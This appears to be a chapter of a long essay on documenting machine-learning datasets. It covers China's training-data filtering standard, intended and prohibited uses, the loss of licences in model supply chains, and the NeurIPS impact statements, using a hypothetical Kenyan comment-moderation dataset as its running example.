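The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025, requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to remove "illegal and unhealthy" content from their training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, a supplier or an open dataset, the company must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. It must check again after collection and then filter all the remaining training data.

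The standard requires assessors to test the filtering by checking at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images. At least 96% must pass, so a manual sample of 4,000 can contain up to 160 failures. Software must also check at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of the items it checks must pass.

It lists 29 kinds of prohibited content. Many would be uncontroversial elsewhere, such as terrorist propaganda, breaches of privacy and discrimination by ethnicity or sex. Others protect the state, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and content that harms the national image. According to *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, the American research centre CSET's translation of a companion draft, "safety" there includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

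The standard's stated reason is that generative AI has created many new security risks and urgently needs minimum safety rules. There is also a case for removal outside China. Chatbot users will probably never see the documentation for the training data, so a warning there cannot protect them. The Llama 2 experiment suggests that a few thousand documents can matter.

Ceron and colleagues consider real neutrality unattainable and want developers to document a dataset's political composition so that others can trace and audit a model's behaviour. Yang and Roberts add the practical reason that people struggle to work out afterwards which views are missing. Users can filter a well-described dataset, but they cannot restore comments that its creators deleted. The Chinese standard's transparency rules require companies to disclose such things as a service's limitations and the personal information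 it collects, but not what they filtered out of the training data.

The Kenyan dataset would probably fail the Chinese test. About 6.5% of its comments contain a slur, so if assessors counted all of these as discriminatory, a company could not use any of the 20,000 comments to train a chatbot. But the standard also calls for companies to use software that recognises prohibited content, and developers usually train such software on examples of that content. It recommends that companies store data labelled for safety purposes separately. This would suit the Kenyan comments, with a full description for people who build moderation tools and a warning against adding the file to a general training collection.

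Describing the political opinion in a dataset is a better default than removing it, because whoever decides what to remove can also remove criticism of themselves. The case for removal is stronger for material that endangers particular people or that a community never agreed to share.

### Whether a neutral scale exists

Any measure of slant needs a midpoint, and people with different politics will put it in different places. Ciston argues that no choice about a dataset is neutral and that taking "no position" is also a position. Yang and Roberts question what an unbiased attitude to democracy or surveillance would look like. If they are right, a published slant score might only make one group's opinions look like a measurement.

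Defenders of rating scales usually argue that others can dispute a scale if it is disclosed. Li and colleagues took their ratings from State Media Monitor, a database that places outlets on seven levels of state control. In 2025 the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from the independent group to the controlled one. This change raised the share of American state-media pages in the English collection that came from controlled outlets from zero to 58.3%.

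Those articles had not changed. But Li and colleagues named their source and published the detailed ratings, so a reader who rejects the new rating can recalculate the result. They also repeated their main comparison with the 2022 ratings. With those ratings, the controlled share rose from 33% to 82% instead of from 39% to 93%, so the upward trend does not depend on the disputed decision.

The creators of the Kenyan dataset could test their own scale by asking supporters of the two main candidates, A and B, to judge the same 1,000 comments. Suppose A's supporters count 300 comments favouring A and 220 favouring B, while B's supporters count 340 favouring A and 180 favouring B. Both groups find more comments favouring A, by a ratio of between 1.4 and 1.9 to 1. If the groups disagreed about which candidate more comments favoured, the creators should report that disagreement instead of an average.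 A left–right scale built for European parties would be much less useful to the company in Mombasa.

The reply fails when readers cannot examine the data or afford to repeat the work, which is likely when a small community disputes how a large company has classified the community's history. It also offers little help with censorship, because readers who disagree with a score can rejudge only the comments that are in the dataset.

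## Intended, discouraged and prohibited uses

A user who knows exactly what a dataset contains still has to decide whether it suits a particular job. Creators can make four different statements about that, and documentation often runs them together:

- Purpose: why the creators made the dataset.
- Demonstrated use: a job for which someone has tested the data and found that they work.
- Out-of-scope use: a job for which the creators say the data are unfit.
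- Prohibited use: a job that the licence forbids. A licence is the set of legal terms on which the creators release the data.

For the Kenyan comments, the four might look like this:

| Statement | Kenyan comments |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Training comment-moderation software |
| Demonstrated use | Flagging abusive English comments for a person to review; in a test on comments from the same months, a model matched 92% of the labels |
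| Out-of-scope use | Deleting Swahili comments automatically, because the annotators called 15% of harmless ones abusive |
| Prohibited use | Working out any person's ethnic community or political opinions |

### Why one statement cannot replace another

A dataset's stated purpose describes what its creators hoped it would do. The Kenyan dataset was meant to help moderate comments in both Swahili and English, but its labels are harsher on harmless comments in Swahili than in English.

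Even an excellent score on a dataset's intended task can mislead. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) is a set of more than 13,000 photographs from the web, published in 2007 for researchers to test whether software can tell if two pictures show the same person. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) reports that the best accuracy on LFW's easiest test rose from 84.5% in 2010 to 99.9%. Commercial systems produced only 3 of the 38 results added to the LFW website before 2014, but 41 of the 49 added after 2016.

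In 2019 Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) gained a warning from its creators that nobody should use it to conclude that an algorithm is "suitable for any commercial purpose". Its home page gives the reasons. The set has no babies, very few children or people over 80, relatively few women, and few or no people from many ethnic groups. It is too small for firm conclusions about such groups. Checking whether two pictures show the same person is also a very different problem from finding one face among many, which is what police usually want to do.

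The warning was sound, but LFW never had a licence, and Peng and colleagues point out that the disclaimer carries no legal weight. They found four commercial systems that advertised their LFW scores. An undated support page from SAFR, a face recognition product, lists an accuracy of 99.687% on LFW and describes its figures as "indicative of real-world algorithm performance".

A licence can bind people, but it does not indicate a dataset's quality. A licence that permits everything also permits harmful or unsuitable uses of poor data, and a ban on commercial use may rule out a commercial task for which the data is well suited. Yet users are far more likely to find a licence than a warning. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) examined 100 popular datasets and found that 79% came with licence terms and 2% with a description of uses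 to avoid.

### The two-strangers test

A use statement is clear enough if two outside readers would agree on whether it covers a proposed use. The dataset's creators cannot judge this themselves because they already know what they meant.

The test costs an afternoon. The creators write down 20 possible uses, including some awkward ones, and ask two people from outside the project to sort them into "covered" and "not covered". Suppose the two agree on 16. If each of them had answered by tossing a coin, they would have agreed on about 10, so their agreement beyond chance is

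(0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The four disputed uses matter more than the score, because they show which words need work. The test measures clarity only. Two strangers would agree every time about "suitable for any purpose", which is perfectly clear and false.

Suppose the creators of the Kenyan dataset first write that it is "for research on and moderation of online content in East Africa". They then try a longer version:

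The creators have evidence for one use of the dataset, flagging abusive English comments on Kenyan websites for a person to review. They tested this only on comments from January to August 2022 and have no evidence about websites in other countries. The labels are unfit for deleting Swahili comments automatically. The licence forbids using the data, or any dataset or model made from them, to infer a person's ethnic community or political opinions.

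Strangers would probably agree that both versions cover moderating comments in Kenya. But the short version would let the company in Mombasa delete Swahili comments automatically, while the longer one makes clear that the company needs human reviewers or better labels for half its platform.

Readers of the short version would disagree about whether the dataset is suitable for moderating Swahili comments in Tanzania. One would point to "East Africa", and another might object that every comment comes from a Kenyan website. Readers of the longer version should agree that the creators have no evidence either way, which doesn't mean the dataset is unfit. A Tanzanian company therefore has good reason to check before relying on the dataset. The company could have local speakers judge comments from its own site, much as the second panel did for the Kenyan labels, and compare their answers with the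 software's.

Wording matters most for profiling voters by ethnicity. A campaign consultant could describe this as "research on online content", and a stranger might accept that. The longer version forbids it. The data are also unsuitable for such profiling, since nobody recorded the commenters' communities, but giving that as the reason for the ban would wrongly imply that a consultant could solve the problem by adding accurate guesses, when accurate profiles would endanger more people.

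A ban can easily be too broad or too narrow. Forbidding "any use concerning ethnicity" would stop a researcher from counting the insults aimed at each community. A ban on profiling "a person" might be too narrow, because strangers would disagree about whether it covers a consultant who scores neighbourhoods. The creators could add "or the residents of a place" and run the test again.

### How uses drift

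Researchers routinely take a dataset made for one task and use it for another. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured this with records from Papers With Code, a website that catalogued research papers and their datasets. Across 133 tasks, the median share of dataset use that relied on data made for a different task was 57.8%. The median was 71.9% in computer vision and 27.4% in language processing. Only about 7% of the papers on generating images used a test dataset made for that purpose.

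Most research communities had created more datasets than they had borrowed, so a shortage of purpose-made data does not explain this borrowing. Koch and colleagues suggest that researchers prefer well-known datasets partly because a good result on one carries prestige. They stress that borrowing is not a fault in itself, and their count includes both researchers who add new labels to suit the new task and those who take the data unchanged. The figures show that a dataset's stated purpose is a poor guide to how people will use it, but they can't show how often the borrowed data were unfit for the new task.

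When a dataset is reused with new labels, those labels need their own evidence that they are sound. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) gives the example of First Impressions V2, whose creators kept the sound and video of an earlier dataset and added transcripts and an "interview" variable for research on explaining a model's decisions. Evidence for the original labels would not show that the interview variable is sound. The paper adds that anyone who repurposes data must check that the licence allows the new purpose.

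Drift in how a dataset is used can also matter to the people in the data, even when it doesn't harm a model. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) recounts the historian Joanna Radin's work on a set of diabetes records from the Pima, an Indigenous people of Arizona. Machine-learning researchers have used the records thousands of times as a practice exercise. Taking part in research had not significantly reduced obesity or diabetes in the community.

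### Retracted data that stayed in use

Peng and colleagues studied how researchers used LFW, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of celebrity faces. DukeMTMC was video of people on Duke University's campus, made for tracking people across several cameras. Their creators removed both datasets from the official websites in April 2019, amid criticism of how they had collected the data and what others were doing with it. The team read 946 papers that cited the three datasets or derived versions, and recorded which papers used the data.

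Researchers continued to use MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC and their derivatives. In papers from 2020, the team counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives and 73 of DukeMTMC or its derivatives. The sample covered about a fifth of the citing papers, so the full totals were probably around five times as high. One author did all the coding, which could have led to some overcounting, but the counts are probably too low overall because the team kept finding derived datasets that were missing from its list.

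Most of this use was of derived versions, which remained available after the originals were taken down. The team could not find the original DukeMTMC anywhere, but two derived datasets still offered its images. Five derived datasets still offered images from MS-Celeb-1M, and the original also survived on file-sharing and archive sites. The team identified 41 derivatives of the three datasets, including pretrained models. It judged that 21 of them enabled a new application that raised ethical questions. Seven added new labels, and three of those seven labelled people by race or ethnicity, so it is reasonable to worry that someone could add ethnic labels to the Kenyan comments.

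The creators of DukeMTMC never meant it for facial recognition, according to the team's earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*. Someone then made a derivative dataset by cropping the videos into pictures of individuals, which software can do easily. This derivative became a popular test of whether a program can recognise the same person on different cameras, a task with obvious uses in surveillance.

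The withdrawals were also unclear. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking the university's research rules, but not through the dataset's official channels. Neither team clearly told people to stop using the data, and the official copies of both licences went offline with the websites. Peng and colleagues think this confusion contributed to the continued use, which is plausible, but they had no clearly announced retraction for comparison.

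Deleting a dataset completely can also cause problems, because researchers may need old data to check past results or study their faults. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* describes the Boston house prices dataset as deprecated but kept online so that people can reproduce earlier work and study social bias, with any other use discouraged. If the Kenyan creators withdrew their comments, a notice at the old address should give the reason, list any uses that remain acceptable, and specify whether the decision covers derived datasets and models.

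### How licences get lost

The terms of MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research. Peng and colleagues found 21 public code repositories offering models trained on the dataset, and only three kept that restriction. The other 18 had licences that permitted commercial use.

ImageNet has similar terms. A company that trained its own product on ImageNet would fairly clearly break them. The legal position is unclear when a company instead downloads a model already trained on ImageNet, even though it gets much the same benefit. When users asked about this online, representatives of two popular software libraries indicated that such use was generally acceptable but said they could give no official answer. The team calls its evidence on commercial use tentative.

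Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, followed 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application built with the model. They compared the types of licence at each step in the chains where every item had a known licence. Permissive licences, which allow almost any use, lasted from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, while every type with heavier obligations lasted in under 7%. Licences written for machine learning, many of which ban particular uses, were kept in 55.8% of the steps from dataset to model but only 4.2% of those from model to application. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has such a licence, but 314 of the 321 StarCoder applications with a known licence had dropped it.

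These figures describe licence labels. The developers of those 314 applications may still have a legal duty to respect StarCoder's terms, and nothing in the study suggests that they did anything the terms forbid. The sample is also unusual, because only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face name their training data. But other studies have found similar patterns. The same team's earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), found that 35.5% of the steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined models derived from other models, including Google's Gemma. Gemma's licence bans sexually explicit uses and requires people to pass on a copy of the agreement, but when the licence changed in a derived model, it most often became one of two permissive licences that contain neither rule.

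Even a copyright notice tends to disappear when developers reuse a dataset or model. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) looked at datasets that supplied both their full licence text and a copyright notice. Only 27.59% of the models trained on them kept the notice, and only 5.75% of applications kept the equivalent notice from a model. Developers would have to pass on a warning about the Swahili labels in the same way, usually without any legal duty to do so.

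People can also distribute a dataset under a licence they have no right to grant. Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, circulated under a permissive licence. A Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. According to Jewitt and colleagues, an American court later held that training on the books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion.

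### The dispute over behavioural-use licences

A behavioural-use licence lets people use, change and share a dataset or model for anything except a list of banned activities. The Responsible AI Licences, for example, add bans on activities such as surveillance and generating misinformation to the usual terms of open-source software. These licences appeal to creators because they can share their work widely and still have legal grounds to object when someone misuses it.

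Critics doubt that anyone can enforce these bans, because the creators would have to discover the misuse, prove that it involved their data, and pay for a lawsuit. Courts do enforce some licence conditions. Jewitt and colleagues cite a Milan ruling that a distributor who broke the terms of a common software licence lost its permission and became an infringer. But outsiders can seldom see whom a government office is profiling, whereas they can often see that a product lacks a required notice. The Kenyan creators would also have difficulty because they did not write the comments. They may own rights only in the labels and the selection, so a consultant who discarded the labels might owe them very little.

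The bans also conflict with the Open Source Definition, the standard that most programmers recognise, which rules out any licence that excludes a field of work. Its defenders fear that every author will add a different list of bans until nobody can safely combine two pieces of software. Supporters of the bans answer that a few harms are serious enough to justify an exception. Creators who agree can reasonably add a ban, but they should not then describe the dataset as open source.

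The burden of reading dataset terms falls mostly on small users. The popular sentence-comparison model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 lists 21 training datasets. Nine have no declared licence, and three require anyone who adapts them to keep the same terms. A large company can give such a list to its lawyers, but a two-person charity may abandon a harmless project or skip the terms altogether. Someone who intends to profile voters will ignore them. Standard wording would help, and *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, from Princeton University's research centre CITP, suggests that a proposed American research facility publish standard dataset licences, because dataset creators are not legal experts.

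These objections are good reasons to keep the list of bans short. Uses for which the dataset is unfit are better handled with a warning, since a legal ban on automatic Swahili moderation would also stop a company that had corrected the labels. A ban makes sense for ethnic profiling, which better data would make worse. A conference or funder can enforce a clear rule even if the creators never sue. Peng and colleagues recommend that conferences ask authors to certify that they complied with each dataset's terms.

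A ban on certain uses of a dataset should be clear enough that two strangers would agree on what it forbids, and several well-known ones would fail that test. DukeMTMC's licence barred "commercial purposes", which does not cover use by police forces and intelligence agencies. MS-Celeb-1M's terms did not make clear whether they covered trained models. Creators can fix both problems by naming the activity they object to and stating that the ban extends to models and derived datasets.

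### Uses that nobody foresaw

A common objection to all such statements is that creators cannot predict how people will use their data. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (2022) acknowledges that its label may miss harms from uses it does not list, especially when the data are new or change often. For example, LFW was released in 2007, and during the COVID-19 pandemic another team added masks to its faces to help software recognise people wearing masks, a use that its creators could not have been expected to warn against.

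Dataset creators can state the conditions under which their evidence holds without predicting every use. A capacitor's datasheet, for example, gives the voltages and temperatures within which the part works rather than a list of suitable circuits. From the statement "Faces are mostly uncovered", a user in 2020 could have learned that LFW scores did not apply to masked people. From "All comments come from Kenyan websites", a Tanzanian company can learn that the evidence does not extend to Tanzania, even if the creators never thought about that country.

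| Condition for the Kenyan comments | When the data may stop being valid | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Comments date from the 2022 election campaign | Slang or subjects have changed | Have local speakers label a few hundred recent comments and compare |
| Writers used Kenyan websites | Much of the platform's audience is elsewhere | Test each country separately |
| Labels follow the creators' definition of abuse | The platform's rules differ, for example on insulting politicians | Relabel a sample under the platform's rules |
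| A person reviews every flagged comment | The software deletes comments by itself | Measure wrongful deletions in each language first |

Conditions like these are better at addressing whether a dataset is fit for a use than whether the use is harmful. Critics of masked-face recognition object that it exposes people who want to hide their faces, and the objection gets stronger as the software improves. To address that kind of use, creators have to name it in advance or respond when it appears. Ciston puts part of the duty on users, who should look for ethical problems beyond those the creators outlined, because changed circumstances or the new use may have created more.

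Creators can also overuse the excuse that they could not foresee future technology. Peng and colleagues observe that the slurs used to label pictures of people in ImageNet were already offensive when the dataset came out in 2009, but the curators removed them only after public criticism in 2019. They could have found the slurs by looking at the labels.

Peng and colleagues therefore want creators to keep monitoring how people use a dataset, update its terms, and require permission for derived versions outside an approved list. The creators they spoke to worried that this would add work to a job that already earns little credit. A small team could at least date its use statement and say when it will stop reviewing the terms. A user in 2030 would then know that nobody had checked the Kenyan conditions since, say, 2024.

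## Social impact statements

A social impact statement describes how the use of a dataset may help or harm people, including people who have never heard of it. For example, a company could use the Kenyan comments exactly as their creators intended and still silence people unfairly. "The annotators called 15% of harmless Swahili comments abusive" is a claim about data, which a second panel can check against the file. Even if it is true, a claim about people such as "Swahili speakers will lose harmless comments during a campaign" could be false, for example if no platform ever trains software on the labels.

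### The chain from data to people

To get from a fault in the labels to its effect on people, creators have to fill in the steps between.

| Step | Kenyan comments | How sure the creators can be |
|---|---|---|
| Property of the data | Annotators called 15% of harmless Swahili comments abusive, and 5% of harmless English ones | Fairly sure, because a second panel checked the labels |
| Likely behaviour of a model | Software trained on the labels flags harmless Swahili comments more often | Probable, and easy to test on harmless comments kept out of the training data |
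| Setting of use | A platform deletes flagged comments automatically | Unknown, because each company decides for itself |
| People affected | Swahili speakers, especially those whose slang the annotators did not know | Partly a guess, because nobody has tested the slang explanation |
| Size and reversibility | Tens of thousands of comments a month on a large platform; moderators can restore them, but perhaps after the argument is over | Depends on all the steps above |

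The whole prediction can be no more certain than its least certain step. Creators who write only that the data "may harm Swahili speakers" do not tell readers which step that is. If they give their confidence in each step separately, the company in Mombasa can replace their guess about the setting with what it knows about its own platform.

### Counting the affected comments

Suppose the company's platform receives one million comments a month, half in Swahili and half in English, and 90% of the comments in each language are harmless. Suppose also that the model copies the annotators' errors exactly. Each month it would wrongly flag:

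- Swahili: 500,000 × 0.90 × 0.15 = 67,500 comments
- English: 500,000 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 22,500 comments

The difference of 45,000 comments is an estimate based on the check of the labels, which put the true gap between 6 and 14 percentage points. The model could therefore wrongly flag 27,000 to 63,000 more comments in Swahili than in English. This range assumes that the model copies the errors in the labels. It might do worse, as did the models trained on the tweets that Sap and colleagues studied.

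The creators also need to calculate how the mistakes affect individual people. Someone who posts ten harmless Swahili comments in a month would have an 80% chance of having at least one flagged (1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80), compared with 40% for someone who posts ten in English. These figures assume that the mistakes are random. If slang causes them, people who use the slang will lose comments repeatedly, while other Swahili speakers will rarely lose any.

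If people review each flag before the platform deletes anything, and clear 90% of the harmless comments, monthly losses would fall to 6,750 in Swahili and 2,250 in English. But reviewers who do not know the slang may repeat the annotators' mistakes. If they clear 90% of the harmless English comments but only half of the Swahili ones, the losses would be 2,250 in English and 33,750 in Swahili. Review would then cut total losses by 60% but raise the ratio of Swahili to English losses from 3:1 to 15:1. A creator who recommends human review should therefore add that the reviewers need to know the local slang.

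Review also affects the people who do it. If the software catches 80% of the 100,000 abusive comments, reviewers will face 170,000 flags a month. At 30 seconds each, that is about 1,400 hours of work, or nearly nine full-time jobs, and almost half of what they read will be abuse. The platform must also decide whether to hide flagged comments until they are reviewed. A two-day delay may matter little in an argument about football, but a comment posted on the eve of an election would appear too late to inform voters.

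The same software would spare the targets of abuse 80,000 comments a month, which is a large benefit. But the 80% figure is an assumption, and the creators would have to measure it before claiming the benefit as confidently as the harm.

### What NeurIPS authors wrote

The largest trial of impact statements concerned research papers in general, not datasets. In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a broader impact section on its positive and negative consequences for society. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the sections from all 1,898 accepted papers. The median length was 138 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, which the rules allowed for theoretical work, and the shortest statements were just "Not applicable". At the other extreme, the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had more than 4,300 words on misuse, fairness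 and energy use.

Authors seem to have emphasised positive effects over negative ones. Words meaning "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, since an author can imply a benefit just by mentioning healthcare. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) found a similar tendency when they read 300 of the statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Some authors left out negative effects altogether, and others added a brief caveat at the end, such as "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities".

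Many statements also left out steps in the chain. About 64% mentioned who might be affected, but often named only a field, such as healthcare. Only 10% indicated when the impact might occur, usually only as "immediate" or "long-term". Efficiency was the most common theme that Nanayakkara and colleagues counted, at 30%, but authors did not always explain how faster software would matter to anyone outside the laboratory.

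NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year. The programme chairs explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. On the new checklist, authors indicated whether they had discussed potential negative effects, and "no" was an acceptable answer. Any discussion now counted towards the page limit, which the chairs raised by one page to make room.

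Most authors then stopped writing about social impact. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found statements in 32.9% of them. The search may have missed statements worded differently. The team read 12 of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no statements, but even if one in five of the 1,566 had one, a sample of 12 would miss them all about 7% of the time. Even so, the fall from roughly 90% is too large for missed statements to explain.

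The remaining statements were not obviously better. Liu and colleagues read 231 of them closely. Although NeurIPS had asked about negative effects, 36% discussed positive ones. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm, and 2% had carried one out. Authors often left this work to "practitioners" and told them to be careful, without saying about what.

Requiring a section can at least get authors to write one. The main language-processing conferences, ACL and EMNLP, made a limitations section compulsory in 2022. *What Limits Us?* (2026) found that 0.6% of the papers these conferences accepted from then until 2025 lacked one, and about half of those discussed limitations elsewhere. However, a limitations section is easier to write than an impact statement, because authors know more about their own methods than about other people's lives. Counting sections also doesn't measure their quality.

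For ordinary papers, NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist but no separate section. Authors who submit a dataset must fill in the new metadata on social impact, a requirement closer to the 2020 rule.

### Anticipating harm from particular biases

Few of the NeurIPS authors had a method for working out who might suffer. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, propose starting from a known bias and asking people what harm they would expect from it. They wrote short scenarios about software for diagnosing disease or hiring staff. In each scenario, the software had one of five biases, such as unrepresentative training data or use in a setting it was not built for, and the participant had a role, such as patient, developer or hospital.

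The participants were 251 students at two European universities. After an hour-long lecture on bias and harm, each student judged two scenarios and chose up to two harms from a list. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'.

Participants expected the same bias to cause different harms in different settings. When the model was too simple to capture differences between people, 80% of answers for patients included damage to health or wellbeing. For job applicants, the most common choice was the loss of a service or benefit, at 47%. Participants also expected harm to people other than patients and applicants, such as extra work for the software's developers.

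These percentages are rough because each scenario drew about 16 responses, which gives a margin of error of around 20 points or more. Tantalaki and colleagues tested whether the expected harms varied with the type of bias in eight combinations of setting and role. The variation met the usual 95% standard in only one combination, and met a looser 90% standard, which the researchers chose for exploration, in four more. Within those five, they highlighted 23 of about 205 pairings of a bias with a harm, compared with the ten or so that chance alone would have produced.

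A more fundamental limitation is that the study measured what students expected biased software to do, rather than its actual effects. Some participants chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios that contained no violence. The researchers also left out broad effects on society because these are hard to trace to a single decision about data.

ECHO is therefore more useful for identifying questions than for answering them. The Kenyan creators could write scenarios for a commenter, a candidate who receives abuse, a paid reviewer and the platform's owner. If several people in the reviewer's role mentioned distress, the creators would know to ask about it, but they would still need evidence on how often it occurs.

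### Who has the evidence

No single group can observe every stage from annotation to moderation. The dataset's Kenyan creators know how the annotators worked, outsiders can test a finished model, and only the platform knows how many comments it deletes and whether it restores them.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found a similar division in the reporting on large general-purpose models. They scored 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, on a scale from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (an evaluation with enough detail to interpret). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

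The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of outsiders, because the team found their papers by searching for topics such as bias and privacy, so each paper was likely to treat its topic in depth. A developer's report covers a model as a whole and scores zero on any topic it omits. But outsiders can't always supply the information that developers leave out. Only 8% of the developers' reports covered the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content, and outsiders had published almost nothing on the subject. Without the developer's records, outsiders can't find out how many people did the work or in which countries.

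Reuel and colleagues also excluded effects such as lost trust or greater inequality, because those depend on where and how people use a model. Even a perfect score in their study would not cover the later steps of the chain. For example, someone could show that a model flags too much Swahili without knowing whether any Kenyans had comments removed.

Well-known work also gets more outside attention. The most evaluated models came from the United States, followed by China. The creators of a small Kenyan dataset probably cannot count on anyone else to study its effects, so their own statement matters more and its errors are less likely to be found.

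### Objections to predicting impact

Many researchers doubt that creators should make such predictions at all. A dataset's effects depend on choices that other people make later. The creators of the Kenyan comment dataset, for example, do not control whether a platform hires reviewers. Some NeurIPS authors concluded that application-dependent consequences are too difficult to discuss.

But creators can state what would follow from each choice without predicting which one a company will make:

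If a platform deletes flagged comments without review, software trained on these labels will probably remove about 15% of harmless Swahili comments, compared with 5% of harmless English ones. The harm may be greatest for people who use slang from outside Nairobi, but nobody has tested this. Reviewers who know the slang could prevent most of the harm by checking each flagged comment before it is deleted. The software may also protect people from abuse, but nobody has measured how much abuse it would miss.

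A platform could test a conditional statement like this by running the software and having Swahili speakers check a sample of the flags. If they found that the rate was 8%, the statement would be wrong. No such check could disprove "impact depends on use".

Conditions help little with slow changes, such as Swahili speakers giving up on a platform. The creators don't know whether such changes will happen, but they can name what someone should watch, such as the number of people who stop commenting after a deletion.

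Another complaint is that authors use impact statements to advertise their work. The NeurIPS statements support this complaint, though Ashurst and colleagues suggest that some authors confused the requirement with the broader impact sections of grant applications, which often focus on benefits. Asking only about harm reduced the advertising but did not end it. It also leaves out the benefits, which a platform needs to compare with the harm when deciding whether to use the software. Creators could instead take every claimed benefit through the same chain. They would then have to replace "promotes healthy online debate" with the number of abusive comments removed in a particular setting, and give evidence for it.

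Compulsory statements also tend to become boilerplate. Many of the NeurIPS opt-outs repeated the official wording almost exactly, and in a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, just under half of authors had spent less than an hour on their statement. The conference had given them little guidance and few examples. A simple way to check whether a statement is specific to its dataset is to paste it into the documentation of a different one and see if it still reads as true.

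Questions from an informed reader may improve a paper more than a better form would. In 2021 NeurIPS sent some papers to ethics reviewers, and Liu and colleagues studied the 96 reviews that were public. Reviewers recommended adding something to the paper in two-thirds of these reviews, and steps to reduce harm in about a quarter. One team had used Tiny Images, the withdrawn collection with slurs among its labels, because an earlier paper had, and promised to replace it after the review. Most of the public reviews concerned accepted papers, while those for 215 rejected papers stayed private, so the sample may make the process look more cooperative than it was. Authors also had a strong reason to cooperate, since the reviews could affect whether the conference accepted their work.

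Fear of liability is harder to answer. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said companies don't report their environmental impact because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another described playing down bias because of the political climate. Ten interviews cannot show how common this is, but the incentive is clear. If a creator admits that the labels treat Swahili speakers unfairly, critics, and perhaps a claimant's lawyer, can use the admission against them.

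NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers of dataset papers to generally reward authors for being open about negative effects, as the chairs did in 2021. This may protect authors from rejection, but it doesn't protect them from lawsuits. Reuel and colleagues therefore suggest safe harbours, rules that shield people who report problems in good faith, though they have no evidence yet on how well these would work for impact statements. Requiring disclosure from everyone would also help, because honest creators would no longer look worse than rivals who say nothing.

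Perhaps the most serious doubt is whether computer scientists know enough about other people's lives to foresee what will hurt them. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a critic who feared that the statements would be closer to "speculative fiction". Only three of the 1,898 papers at NeurIPS in 2020 had an author at an African institution, so few of the people writing the statements would have known what happens when a Kenyan platform deletes a comment in coastal slang.

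The creators should consult the people affected before they finalize the labels. They could pay commenters from Mombasa and Kisumu, women who have stood for office, and working moderators to review real comments that were wrongly flagged or missed. A moderator might point out that users whose comments vanish without explanation assume the government is responsible. The creators could then recommend that platforms give a reason for each deletion, which they might never have thought of on their own.

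Consultation also has limits. A dozen people cannot speak for every Swahili speaker, and they cannot estimate an error rate by discussing it. They may also disagree. For example, a candidate who receives threats might accept more wrongful deletions than a commenter would. The creators should report whom they asked, what those people disagreed about and what changed as a result, even if nothing did.

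## How often disclosures are written, and why they are missing

Most public datasets come with no statement about bias or social impact. Published estimates of the share that have one range from under a tenth to about three-quarters, mainly because the researchers looked in different places and disagreed about what qualifies as a statement. Few dataset creators recheck their labels, trace each likely harm and consult the people affected.

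### Dataset cards on Hugging Face

The largest count comes from *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024), which collected the documentation of all 24,065 datasets that Hugging Face hosted on 16 March 2023. Of these, 14,011 had a dataset card, but 6,578 of the cards were empty, which left 7,433 datasets (30.9%) with any text. A program then looked for the headings in the site's template and checked whether anything was written under them.

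Popular datasets had the fullest cards. The 30.9% of datasets whose cards had text accounted for 95% of all downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% of cards had some content in all five main sections of the template, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets with no downloads.

Dataset creators wrote very little about bias. The section "Considerations for Using the Data", which covers social impact, biases and other limitations, made up 2.1% of the text in the top 100 dataset cards. Descriptions of the dataset and its structure made up about 70%.

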